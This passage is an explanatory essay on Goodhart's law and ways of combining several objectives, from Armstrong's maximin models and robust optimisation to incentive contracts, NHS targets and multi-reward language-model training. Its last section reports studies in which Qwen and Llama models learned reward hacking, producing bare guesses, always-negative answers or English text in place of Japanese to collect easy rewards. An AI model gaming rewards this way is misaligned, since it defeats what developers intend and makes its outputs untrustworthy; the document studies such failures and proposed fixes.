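Armstrong applies the minimum to an agent that doesn't know which variables people care about. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, people care about 105 variables. The agent knows five of them, and knows that the other 100 are on a list of 1,000. All variables start at zero and can't go below it. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x. Some variables on the list are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value.

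If the agent maximises only the five variables it knows, it invests 200 in each, raising each to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. Armstrong then gives it the mean of all 105 variables as its objective. The agent can't calculate this mean, but it can calculate the mean's expected value, because each variable on the list has a 10% chance of mattering. It should invest in each variable in proportion to the square of the probability that it matters, divided by 40 if the variable is stiff. In a third version, the agent maximises the expected value of the lowest of the 105 variables.

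The figures below are for 40 stiff variables, worked out from the costs Armstrong states.

| What the agent maximises | Known variables | Ordinary variables on the list | Stiff variables | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

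When the agent maximises the mean, it spends less than a thousandth of its budget on the 40 stiff variables. Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory, because about four of them probably matter and human values are fragile, meaning that losing one important thing could ruin the rest. When the agent maximises the minimum instead, it spends 62% of its budget on the stiff variables and raises every variable to the same level, but the expected mean falls from 1.15 to 0.62.

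Some of Armstrong's results don't match his stated assumption that stiff variables need 40 times the investment. One is an expected mean of about 0.13. Another is that an agent maximising the expected minimum neglects the stiff variables until there are about 40 of them, which works only if none of them matters. With a factor of 40, the agent would protect even a single stiff variable along with all the others. The behaviour he describes appears if the factor is 1,600, as it is when investing x yields √x/40. His main point still holds, because maximising the minimum makes the agent much more cautious with either factor.

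Such an agent still maximises expected utility, but the objective inside the expectation is now a minimum instead of a mean. The agent is cautious because it believes that a gain in one thing people value can't make up for the loss of another. If that belief is wrong, the agent is wasting most of its budget. Armstrong allows for a smoothed minimum, which would let the agent accept small losses in exchange for large gains. A comment below *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests that if the true objective is a smoothed minimum of some of the features, the best approximation is a smoothed minimum of all of them, with different weights.

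Armstrong acknowledges that somebody has to supply the list of 1,000 variables. In his model, people want every variable to be high, whereas a real agent might suspect that people care about something without knowing whether they want more or less of it. One commenter objected that the relationships between variables may change once the agent starts optimising, and Armstrong replied that an agent that expects such changes will be more cautious. Another commenter doubted that anyone could do the computation with a realistic number of variables.

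### The worst candidate objective

Maximin instead scores each option by its lowest score under any candidate objective, and the agent chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Once the agent has decided which candidates to admit, its credences in them don't affect the choice.

Suppose only one variable in Armstrong's model is stiff, taking 1,600 times as many resources to raise as each of the others, and it has a 10% chance of mattering. An agent that maximises the expected minimum raises it to only 0.07 and everything else to 0.99, for an expected result of 0.90. A maximin agent with the same minimum as its objective considers the worst case across all possible sets of 105 variables. Because some of these sets contain the stiff variable, the agent raises everything to 0.62, and would do so even if the stiff variable had a one-in-a-million chance of mattering.

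Maximin can also be combined with the mean. In the case with 40 stiff variables at 40 times the cost, the agent assumes that all 40 matter and raises them to about 0.25. It raises the ordinary variables to 0.63 and the known ones to 10, more than the expected-mean agent does, because only the known variables matter under every candidate.

AI researchers have used worst-case reasoning about reward functions since at least 2017, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design. In this method, an agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. In new situations, it can then be cautious wherever the reward functions that fit this evidence disagree.

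Karwowski and colleagues derived a worst-case rule in 2023, in addition to their rule for stopping early. The candidates are all reward functions within a given angle of the proxy. The agent describes its behaviour by how often it visits each state and takes each action, and splits this list of numbers into a part that points in the direction of the proxy and a part at right angles to it. It then maximises

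(part along the proxy) − tan(angle) × (part at right angles)

Behaviour that doesn't contribute to the proxy could be harmful under some candidate objective, so the agent incurs a penalty for it. The penalty rate is 0.58 at an angle of 30 degrees and 1.73 at 60 degrees.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead defines the candidates by correlation. They are all the reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations encountered by a reference policy, which represents familiar behaviour. The correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never encounters, so it could be arbitrarily bad there.

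If the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, each candidate is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the unknown part is low exactly where the agent goes more often than the reference policy did. The worst-case reward is then

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

P is the agent's average proxy score. D measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. To calculate D, we divide the agent's frequency for each situation by the reference policy's, subtract 1 and square the result, then average these squares using the reference policy's frequencies as weights. Subtracting P² removes the part of the change that the proxy accounts for.

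For example, suppose taxi drivers take each of four routes to the airport equally often, and the proxy scores the routes 1, 1, −1 and −1. An agent that maximises the proxy could always take the first route or alternate between the first two, since P is 1 in both cases. If it always takes the first, D is 3, so at r = 0.8 the worst-case reward is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2 ≈ −0.05, slightly below the taxi drivers' reward of 0. If it alternates, D is 1, the penalty is zero and the worst-case reward is 0.8, so an agent that maximises the worst-case reward would alternate.

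The penalty is very large for unusual behaviour. If the agent always takes a route that drivers choose once in 10,000 trips, D is 9,999 and the penalty at r = 0.8 is about 60, so the agent avoids the route unless its proxy score is extremely high. Like a quantiliser, the agent stays close to behaviour that people have tried, but here the limit follows from an assumption about the proxy.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a similar penalty. The scores in this table are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0.

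| Simulated task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Training a language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin did much better in the worst case, as it was trained to do. On the true reward, its gain was smaller than ORPO's by about a quarter in traffic control and a third with the language model. In the pandemic simulation, maximin ended up above the reference policy and ORPO below it.

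However, the worst-case scores are all negative. An agent that copied the reference policy would score 0 under every candidate, so it would beat every policy in the table by the maximin criterion. Training therefore didn't find the policy that is best in theory. The maximin policies improved on the reference policy because they scored much higher under the true reward than under the worst candidate.

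### The price of maximin

Maximin would help the program in the earlier example, which chose a paved arena at the expense of the park's wildlife. The mixed park's worst score is 0.5, while the arena and the nature reserve each score 0 on at least one metric. Maximin therefore selects the mixed park, which lowers expected value by only 0.02.

Now suppose someone suggests that the town might really want parking spaces, and the program gives this a credence of 1%. The mixed park scores only 0.05 on parking, while leaving the site as it is scores 0.1 on all four objectives. Maximin now recommends leaving the site alone, even though its expected score is 0.1 and the mixed park's is 0.57. The result would be the same at a credence of one in a billion. An agent that uses maximin therefore has to exclude very improbable candidates before it starts, and it needs credences to decide which ones to exclude.

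In Liu and colleagues' experiments, r determines which candidates the agent admits. They trained traffic policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained with 0.3 and 0.4 achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy. In theory, a very small r should keep the agent close to the reference policy, so some of these failures probably happened because the optimisation is difficult. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r without information about the true reward. If people can score a sample of situations by the true reward, they can estimate the correlation and use the lower end of its confidence interval as r.

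A second version of the method narrows the set of candidates by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars, with no negative weights. The agent then achieved a true reward of 16.46 in traffic control, almost as much as ORPO, and 3.65 in the pandemic simulation, the best result of any method. Its worst-case scores across such sums were 0.20 and 0.65, so it did guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. But when Liu and colleagues included features of the true reward that the proxy had left out, these scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A narrower set of candidates makes maximin less wasteful, but the guarantee holds only if the true objective is in the set.

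### Letting the candidates bargain

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed rules that protect improbable candidates without ignoring credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a negotiation method that uses the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from a "disagreement point", the result each party gets if they reach no deal. The agent raises each candidate's gain over that point to the power of the credence in that candidate, then multiplies the results. This gives a geometric mean of the gains, weighted by credence.

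If the disagreement point in the park example is 0 for every candidate, the mixed park scores 0.57 when parking is left out. The arena and the reserve score 0, because each gives one candidate no gain. When parking is included with a probability of 1%, the mixed park still scores 0.56, and leaving the site alone scores 0.1. The mixed park's low parking score of 0.05 has little effect, because 0.05 to the power of 0.01 is 0.97. If the mixed park had no parking at all, though, the product would be zero, so even an improbable candidate can rule out a plan that gives it no gain.

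Bargaining also avoids the problem of comparing units, since multiplying one candidate's scores by 100 changes every product by the same factor. But the agent has to choose a disagreement point, the scores each candidate would get without a deal. Suppose the supply teacher can divide the lesson between spelling, arithmetic and exam technique, which yield up to 10, 10 and 7 points. If both scores would be zero without a deal, the teacher should spend the whole lesson on exam technique. If a lottery would instead give the lesson to the spelling test with 60% probability and to the arithmetic test with 40%, their expected scores without a deal are 6 and 4. The teacher should then spend about 12% of the lesson on spelling and the rest on exam technique.

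These rules also give up expected value. Without exam technique, the teacher who bargains splits the lesson 60/40 for an expected gain of 5.2 points, compared with 6 from teaching only spelling.

A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mentioned another idea from moral philosophy, Nick Bostrom's parliament. Each candidate gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Over many decisions, they can trade support on questions that matter little to them for support on questions that matter a lot. The wildlife delegates might concede the vote on a car park in the centre to save a marsh. Under a simple majority, a candidate with 51% of the delegates would determine every decision, so the procedure needs rules to protect the minority, and the outcome depends on those rules. An agent that maximises expected value can make the same trades without a parliament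 if it knows how to compare the candidates' units.

### Can averaging absorb the reasons for caution?

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers taking the minimum of the candidate objectives to averaging them needs a reason to expect better results from it. The agent can then include that reason in its average. If a mixture seems likely to cause a disaster, people should ask how bad it would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, and adjust the candidate objectives to reflect the answers.

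He illustrates this with variables that may be necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variables are necessary, but the agent doesn't know which. If one variable becomes negative, the average loses about 1% of its value, because there is a 1% chance that the variable was necessary. The minimum behaves as if all 1,000 were necessary. If one of them is already negative, an agent that maximises the minimum will sacrifice almost everything else of value, however much that is, for a tiny chance of making it positive again.

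Armstrong admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since he designed the average with care and then took the minimum of the same candidates. He also says that he hasn't fully proved his argument, and that the minimum might be safer in practice if people make mistakes when writing down all their trade-offs. Most real cases involve this risk. The ministry at the start of this section can say that science and reading don't replace each other, but it would struggle to give a probability for every exchange rate. A simple rule with a known bias may then do less damage than an elaborate average with unknown errors. Even so, the park example suggests building caution into the objective where possible, because the least plausible candidate can determine the result when taking a minimum.

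One commenter gave an example in which it is sensible to predict the worst case. A driver has to take one of two roads, and an enemy who knows how the driver chooses has one landmine to place. A driver who always takes the same road will hit the mine. Tossing a coin reduces the risk to a half, wherever the mine is. To find this strategy, the driver has to consider the worst place for the mine under each way of choosing, because the enemy will put it there.

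## What happens when people game the metrics?

The enemy with the landmine reacts to how the driver chooses. People react to metrics in the same way once those metrics are used to pay, rank or promote them. If a school pays its teachers by a mixture of metrics, the mixture becomes a target, and teachers who know the weights will work out how best to respond. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, although the teachers need not intend any harm.

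### Effort moves to the metric that pays

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can't measure all of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance, so the bonus rates are the weights in a published mixture of metrics. In the simplest version, the worker is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and dislikes working longer, and all tasks are equally tiring per hour.

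One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills, while nobody measures curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose the teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and the value of the teaching is the square root of (hours on basic skills × hours on thinking). The teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the school can ask for 20 hours on each, which gives a value of 20. Now the school adds a small bonus for test results. Only hours on basic skills earn the bonus, so the teacher works perhaps 42 hours, all on basic skills, and the value falls to zero.

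Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract when the work is worth nothing unless the worker also does an unmeasured task. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

If the tasks don't replace each other so completely, a bonus can be worthwhile, but it should usually be lower than the value of the measured work. Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, and each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes d units of effort away from thinking. If a unit of effort is worth b1 on basic skills and b2 on thinking, their formula for the best bonus rate reduces to

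b1 − d·b2

With b1 = 1 and d = 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5 if effort on thinking is worth 1, and zero if it is worth 2. If it is worth more than 2, the formula penalises good test results. The teacher could avoid the penalty by deliberately letting pupils do badly, so the school should pay no bonus. Noisy tests reduce the best rate further if the teacher dislikes uncertain pay. But if work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the rate should exceed b1. A weight that correctly reflects how much a metric matters can therefore be the wrong rate for a bonus.

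Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, although contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so the builder has less opportunity to save time by doing worse work. An employer can also divide the tasks between workers. For example, a school could pay one teacher a large bonus for basic skills and give another a fixed salary to teach thinking.

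### When does a second metric help?

If the school could measure thinking too, it could reward both tasks and get more than 40 hours of useful work. But when effort is fully interchangeable between the tasks, the teacher will do both only if an hour on each earns the same. The new metric must also reward the right work. If the school grades essays, and drilling pupils in a standard essay plan raises grades faster than teaching them to think, the teacher will drill them. Manheim similarly warns about metrics that people can exploit in the same way. Testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on every test, and it takes up more lesson time.

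In a comment below *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Manheim nevertheless argues that a mixture limits the damage when some metrics only correlate with the goal. Acting on a real cause of the goal should also improve the correlated metrics, whereas raising one of those metrics directly may not improve anything else. He suggested exploring the idea with causal graphs, and a small graph is enough to show when a mixture helps.

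In a simple example, good teaching improves learning, which raises three metrics: test marks, homework and questions asked in class. Each metric also has its own shortcut, such as drilling old test papers, that affects only that metric. An hour of good teaching raises all three metrics by 1 point, while an hour on a shortcut raises one metric by 2.

If the school uses only test marks, the shortcut earns 2 points an hour and good teaching earns 1. With an equal mixture of all three metrics, good teaching still earns 1 point an hour, but each shortcut earns only 2/3. In general, a shortcut that adds g points an hour to one of k equally weighted metrics earns more than good teaching only if g is greater than k.

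The weights should also depend on how easy each metric is to game. If the three shortcuts add 2, 3 and 5 points, the third is worth 5/3 of a point under equal weights, so teachers will use it. With weights of about 48%, 32% and 19%, each shortcut is worth 0.97 points, and good teaching is again the best choice.

Two changes to the diagram defeat the argument.

- **A shared shortcut.** Suppose the teacher marks all three metrics and can inflate every mark at once. If an hour of this adds 2 points to each, it earns 2 points under any weights.
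- **No arrow from learning.** Books at home and museum visits may correlate with learning because wealthier parents provide more of all three. Better teaching raises neither metric, so a mixture of the two pays nothing for it.

Demski replied to Manheim with the example of paperclips and staples, which have no common cause, since making paperclips doesn't produce staples. Manheim answered that he was thinking of uncertainty about causes, where the correct causal structure is more likely than most others to raise all the metrics. His argument therefore applies better to several imperfect measures of one goal than to rival candidates for the goal. He also conceded that no weighting can make up for metrics that are bad enough.

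### Random weights

A published mixture is especially easy to game when people know more than the designer about which metric is easiest to raise. U.S. News ranks American law schools by a published formula, which in 2013 gave 40% to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to resources. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their graduates.

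Ederer and colleagues ask when an employer does better by leaving workers uncertain about the weights. Their model makes three main assumptions:

- There are two tasks, and each worker finds one of them easier. The employer doesn't know which. Effort on one task can fully replace effort on the other as far as the worker's costs are concerned.
- The worker dislikes risk, and so needs higher average pay to accept uncertain pay.
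- The employer wants balanced work, so the task that gets less effort counts for more.

If the employer publishes equal weights, every worker puts all their effort into the task they find easier. Paying more for the harder task would help, but the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because each worker prefers the contract that overpays their easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear contracts makes both kinds of worker do both tasks.

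The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate. A worker who does only the easy task now risks earning very little, and can reduce this risk by working on both.

The next table applies their formulas to one case. The harder task costs 25% more per unit of effort, and the employer's benefit is three quarters of the smaller effort plus a quarter of the larger. The values for risk aversion and measurement noise come from one of their numerical examples. The published contract pays 0.44 per unit on both tasks, while the coin-toss contract pays 1 per unit on one task and nothing on the other. At these rates, the total cost of effort is the same under both contracts.

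| | Published equal weights | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the easier task | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Effort on the harder task | 0 | 0.17 |
| Benefit to the employer | 0.111 | 0.187 |
| Cost of effort | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Cost of risk | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Benefit minus costs | −0.004 | 0.046 |

The worker bears more than twice as much risk under the coin toss, so the employer has to pay a higher fixed wage to compensate. Almost all of the risk cost comes from measurement noise, and only 0.002 comes from the coin itself. Under the coin toss, the worker's pay depends on one noisy metric instead of two, so the errors of the two metrics don't average out.

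The table makes the published contract look worse than it should because it uses too high a rate. With equal weights and the best rate, the published contract gives the employer 0.027, and the best choice of published contracts gives 0.041. The coin toss gives 0.054 at its best rate, still paying nothing for the losing task.

Ederer and colleagues show that the advantage disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. An employer who knows which task is easier can pay more for the harder one. A worker who hardly minds risk won't balance the tasks, and an employer who cares little about balance shouldn't pay for it. The coin toss does best when the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, since a worker then gives up little by balancing them.

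### Randomising is not averaging

An employer who picks one of two metrics by coin toss gives each the same expected weight as an employer who averages them, so a worker who cares only about expected pay will respond to both schemes in the same way. The supply teacher, for example, faced a random metric and still taught only spelling. A worker who dislikes risk will respond differently, because an average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on the other, while a coin toss may count only the low score.

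In the model, the worker values the coin toss the same as a guaranteed payment equal to a smoothed minimum of the two possible payments, so randomising can produce the balanced behaviour that the previous section obtained by changing the formula. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a published nonlinear formula could replace the coin toss at lower cost, but they prefer the coin toss because such a formula would be complicated to describe and hard for workers to understand.

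The employer doesn't have to commit to tossing a fair coin. If it secretly chooses between the two pay schemes while the worker is working, the only equilibrium is the same as with the coin toss. Hidden weights can therefore work like random ones, provided the worker can't guess them.

### Manheim's design advice

Manheim recommends combining diverse metrics when no single one fits the goal, and imagining how people would game each one before introducing it. He also discusses three ways to make a known set of metrics harder to exploit, all of which can seem unfair to the people being judged.

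Keeping a metric secret works only if people understand the goal without knowing the metric. Pupils can study the whole syllabus without knowing the exam questions, but they can't prepare at all if they don't know which subject the exam covers. People also learn what the metric is by watching who gets rewarded, so a secret metric works best if the designer uses it once and then replaces it, as schools do with exam questions.

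An employer that chooses its metrics after seeing the results can drop any that people seem to have gamed. This discourages gaming, because the effort may be wasted. But employees get feedback late, and they may suspect the employer of choosing metrics to justify a decision it has already made. Manheim suggests announcing the procedure in advance, limiting later changes to the weights or to which listed metrics count, and having an outsider decide.

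Random weights make gaming less rewarding, but they also match the goal less well than carefully chosen weights. An employer can combine them with the previous method by specifying a lottery in advance and drawing the weights at the end. The employer can also randomly assign different weights to different groups and compare the results to learn which metrics work.

Another option is to reward people for reaching a fixed standard instead of for every further gain. This reduces the pressure to push a metric to extremes, but people may still cheat to reach the standard. Limits can also turn into targets. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible.

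### Targets in the English health service

In the early 2000s, the National Health Service in England published star ratings of its organisations, based on whether they met a set of known targets. The results were mixed.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency departments: 90% of patients seen within four hours from March 2003, 98% from January 2005 | Patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004 |
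| Ambulances: 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies answered within 8 minutes | England met the target and the other UK countries missed it |
| Family doctors: every patient offered an appointment within two working days | 30% of patients in a survey said they couldn't book three or more working days ahead |

The emergency departments seem to have really improved. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* reports that patient satisfaction rose even though more people were using the service. The ambulance figures allow a comparison, because the other UK countries had the same target but didn't include it in a star rating. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a target only has an effect if missing it threatens an organisation's reputation, as a star rating does.

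Family doctors shifted their effort in response to their target, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Many practices refused to book appointments more than two days ahead, which kept places free for patients who counted towards the target. A second target for advance bookings would have blocked this shortcut. The ambulance and hospital figures may also overstate the improvement. *Improving public services*, a London School of Economics account, reports that hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales by 2002, but that English hospitals and ambulance services appeared to have gamed their ratings.

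In April 2004, the NHS also began paying family doctors by a published weighted sum. Practices earned points on many indicators, including up to 550 for clinical care (*How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*). A point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second, when an average practice could earn up to £68,750 for clinical care. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no relation between the payments and estimated health gains for 28 clinical indicators. The best payment for an indicator also depends on what other work the indicator displaces, but that is unlikely to explain why there was no relation.

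Bevan and Hood, quoted by Ederer and colleagues, proposed making NHS assessments more random, like exams with unseen questions. If hospitals couldn't predict which measures would count, they would have more reason to look after all their patients. But the proposal sacrifices transparency, and Manheim points out that people expect more fairness from public authorities than from private firms.

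## What happens when AI models are trained on several rewards?

The teachers and hospitals in the previous section could work out which measures would count. A language model can exploit a mixture of rewards without knowing its formula, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of rewards: models that predict human ratings, AI judges, and automatic checkers such as the unit tests for a program. Developers often add several rewards together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one reward for a correct answer and another, with its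 own weight, for using the required format. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 was trained with automatic checks, learned reward models and a reward for length. Unlike the members of an ensemble, which all estimate the same thing, these rewards measure different things.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. It converts each answer's total reward into an advantage:

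advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers in a group of eight score 1 and the others score 0, each of the two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

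### An easy reward and a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study what happens when developers add an easy reward to a hard one that matters more. Suppose the hard reward is for correctness and the easy one is for brevity. In their mathematical model, the language model can respond to a prompt in three ways:

- A useless response earns nothing.
- A quick guess always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability η.
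- A careful attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if that fails too.

If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, a careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and a guess only 10%. Yet the guess earns more reward on average, 1.1 compared with 1.01. The two are equally likely to earn both rewards, but otherwise the guess always earns one, while the careful attempt sometimes earns none. The guess's average reward is therefore higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09.

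The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for one reward than for none, and never gives less for both than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually raises the probability of guessing to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so guesses have a higher average advantage than careful attempts, which have a higher one than useless responses. Useless responses disappear, and guesses then replace careful attempts.

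Guesses can take a long time to become the most common response. In one calculation, 45% of the model's responses are careful attempts at the start and 5% are guesses. Careful attempts become more common at first, as useless responses disappear, but after about 10,000 updates 99% of the responses are guesses.

The theorem concerns average updates in a very simple setting, and it doesn't imply that guessing is bad. If the true value of correctness is c and that of brevity is b, careful attempts are better only if ρ·c is greater than b. Developers who valued the two equally would be right to prefer guessing.

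### Training on correctness and brevity

Li and colleagues then trained real language models on hard mathematics problems. They used two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the easy reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another, it went to negative final answers, a deliberate flaw in the grading because only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved within four tries.

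| Reward used in training | Brevity, 4B | Average tokens, brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Easy reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

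With the plain sum and the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B ended up writing a single line with a guessed number. It still solved more problems than before training, probably because the untrained model often hit the 512-token limit.

Programming tasks gave similar results. Training on correctness alone raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved from 0.459 to 0.593. Adding a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds reduced the share to 0.350, as the model produced fast but wrong programs. When the extra reward required finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed, the share fell to 0.108.

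The collapse can come late in training. In a run with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the negative-answer reward, training on the plain sum of the rewards worked as well as training on correctness alone for most of the run. Accuracy with the sum then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

Some runs with Meta's Llama models had milder results. With the brevity reward, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned within the 128-token limit when trained on either the plain sum or the minimum. Its accuracy was roughly 0.55 to 0.62, close to the 0.627 it reached when brevity counted only for correct answers. All three accuracies were well below the 0.766 it reached when trained on correctness alone.

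### A wrong ranking or a failure to learn

A combined reward can fail because it ranks outcomes wrongly, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the bad one. It can also fail when it ranks them correctly, because training reaches the easy reward first and gets stuck there. Scoring the finished models by each formula can show which happened. The next table gives these scores for Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, using the accuracy of single answers.

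| Formula | Score after training on this formula | Score after training with brevity counted only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The model that guesses scores better under the plain sum, so the formula itself is at fault. It scores clearly worse under the other two formulas, but training on them still produced it.

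Dividing by the standard deviation explains much of this failure. Suppose none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the two short answers score 0.1 and the rest score 0. Their advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as with a weight of 1 or 0.001. The weight has an effect only in groups that also contain a correct answer. If a model gets 5% of its answers right and all problems are equally hard, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answers. Correct answers may become even rarer as short guesses become more common.

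Smaller weights therefore often just delay the collapse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward at weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and in every run the model ended up giving almost only negative answers. The same problem occurs in their mathematical model when η is 0 and careful attempts succeed 30% of the time. An algorithm that followed the exact slope of the expected reward would settle on careful attempts as long as brevity had less than 0.3 times the weight of correctness. But GRPO, starting with 60% guesses and 10% careful attempts, settles on guessing even when brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness.

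With Qwen3-4B and the negative-answer reward, however, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse. The model solved 61.6% of the problems, nearly as many as with correctness alone, and only 4% of its answers were negative. The larger model may have learned to solve problems before negative answers could spread. Training on correctness alone raised its accuracy from 5% to 50%, but raised the smaller model's only from 7% to 31%.

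Taking the minimum of the rewards gives a short wrong answer no reward, so the explanation about small weights doesn't apply here. But a bare guess was right about 20% of the time, and guessing is easier to learn than writing a short solution. When the negative-answer reward was included, the model could get a reward on only about 5% of the problems, so it had little to learn from.

### Counting the easy reward only for correct answers

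Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, in which one reward is the anchor and the others count only when an answer earns it. With correctness as the anchor and their usual setting, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If a group contains no correct answer, every answer in it scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, so short guesses no longer spread. They prove that, in their mathematical model, this method leads to careful attempts from any starting point, provided careful attempts sometimes succeed and the two rewards don't always occur together.

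Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved about 5 percentage points fewer of the problems than when trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. The size of the bonus for brevity mattered little. As the bonus varied over a sixteen-fold range, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone and 0.119 for the plain sum of the rewards.

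The method can also choose which reward to use as the anchor. It briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward that changed the model least. The reasoning is that the original model almost never takes shortcuts, such as always giving a negative answer, so learning them requires a large change. On the mathematics problems, the easy rewards changed the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did. The method chose correctness every time, but a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward measures what people care about. Developers who already know which reward matters most don't need this step.

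### Normalising each reward within a group

GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total, so the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Its method standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. This is variance normalisation, with the answers to a single prompt as the set of options.

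One experiment used translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When a Llama model was trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, it learned to write easy English instead of Japanese, which got an almost perfect readability score. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the training, compared the results with the untrained model's translations.

| Model | Preferred after training on the plain sum | Preferred after normalising each reward |
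|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |

The plain sum of the rewards improved two of the three models, but normalising improved all three by more. Repairing the faulty reward can work almost as well. In translation into Chinese, a large penalty for writing in another language raised the Llama model's result with the plain sum from 33.2% to 71.5%, and normalising as well raised it only to 74.0%. Ichihara and colleagues used automatic judges rather than people to rate the translations.

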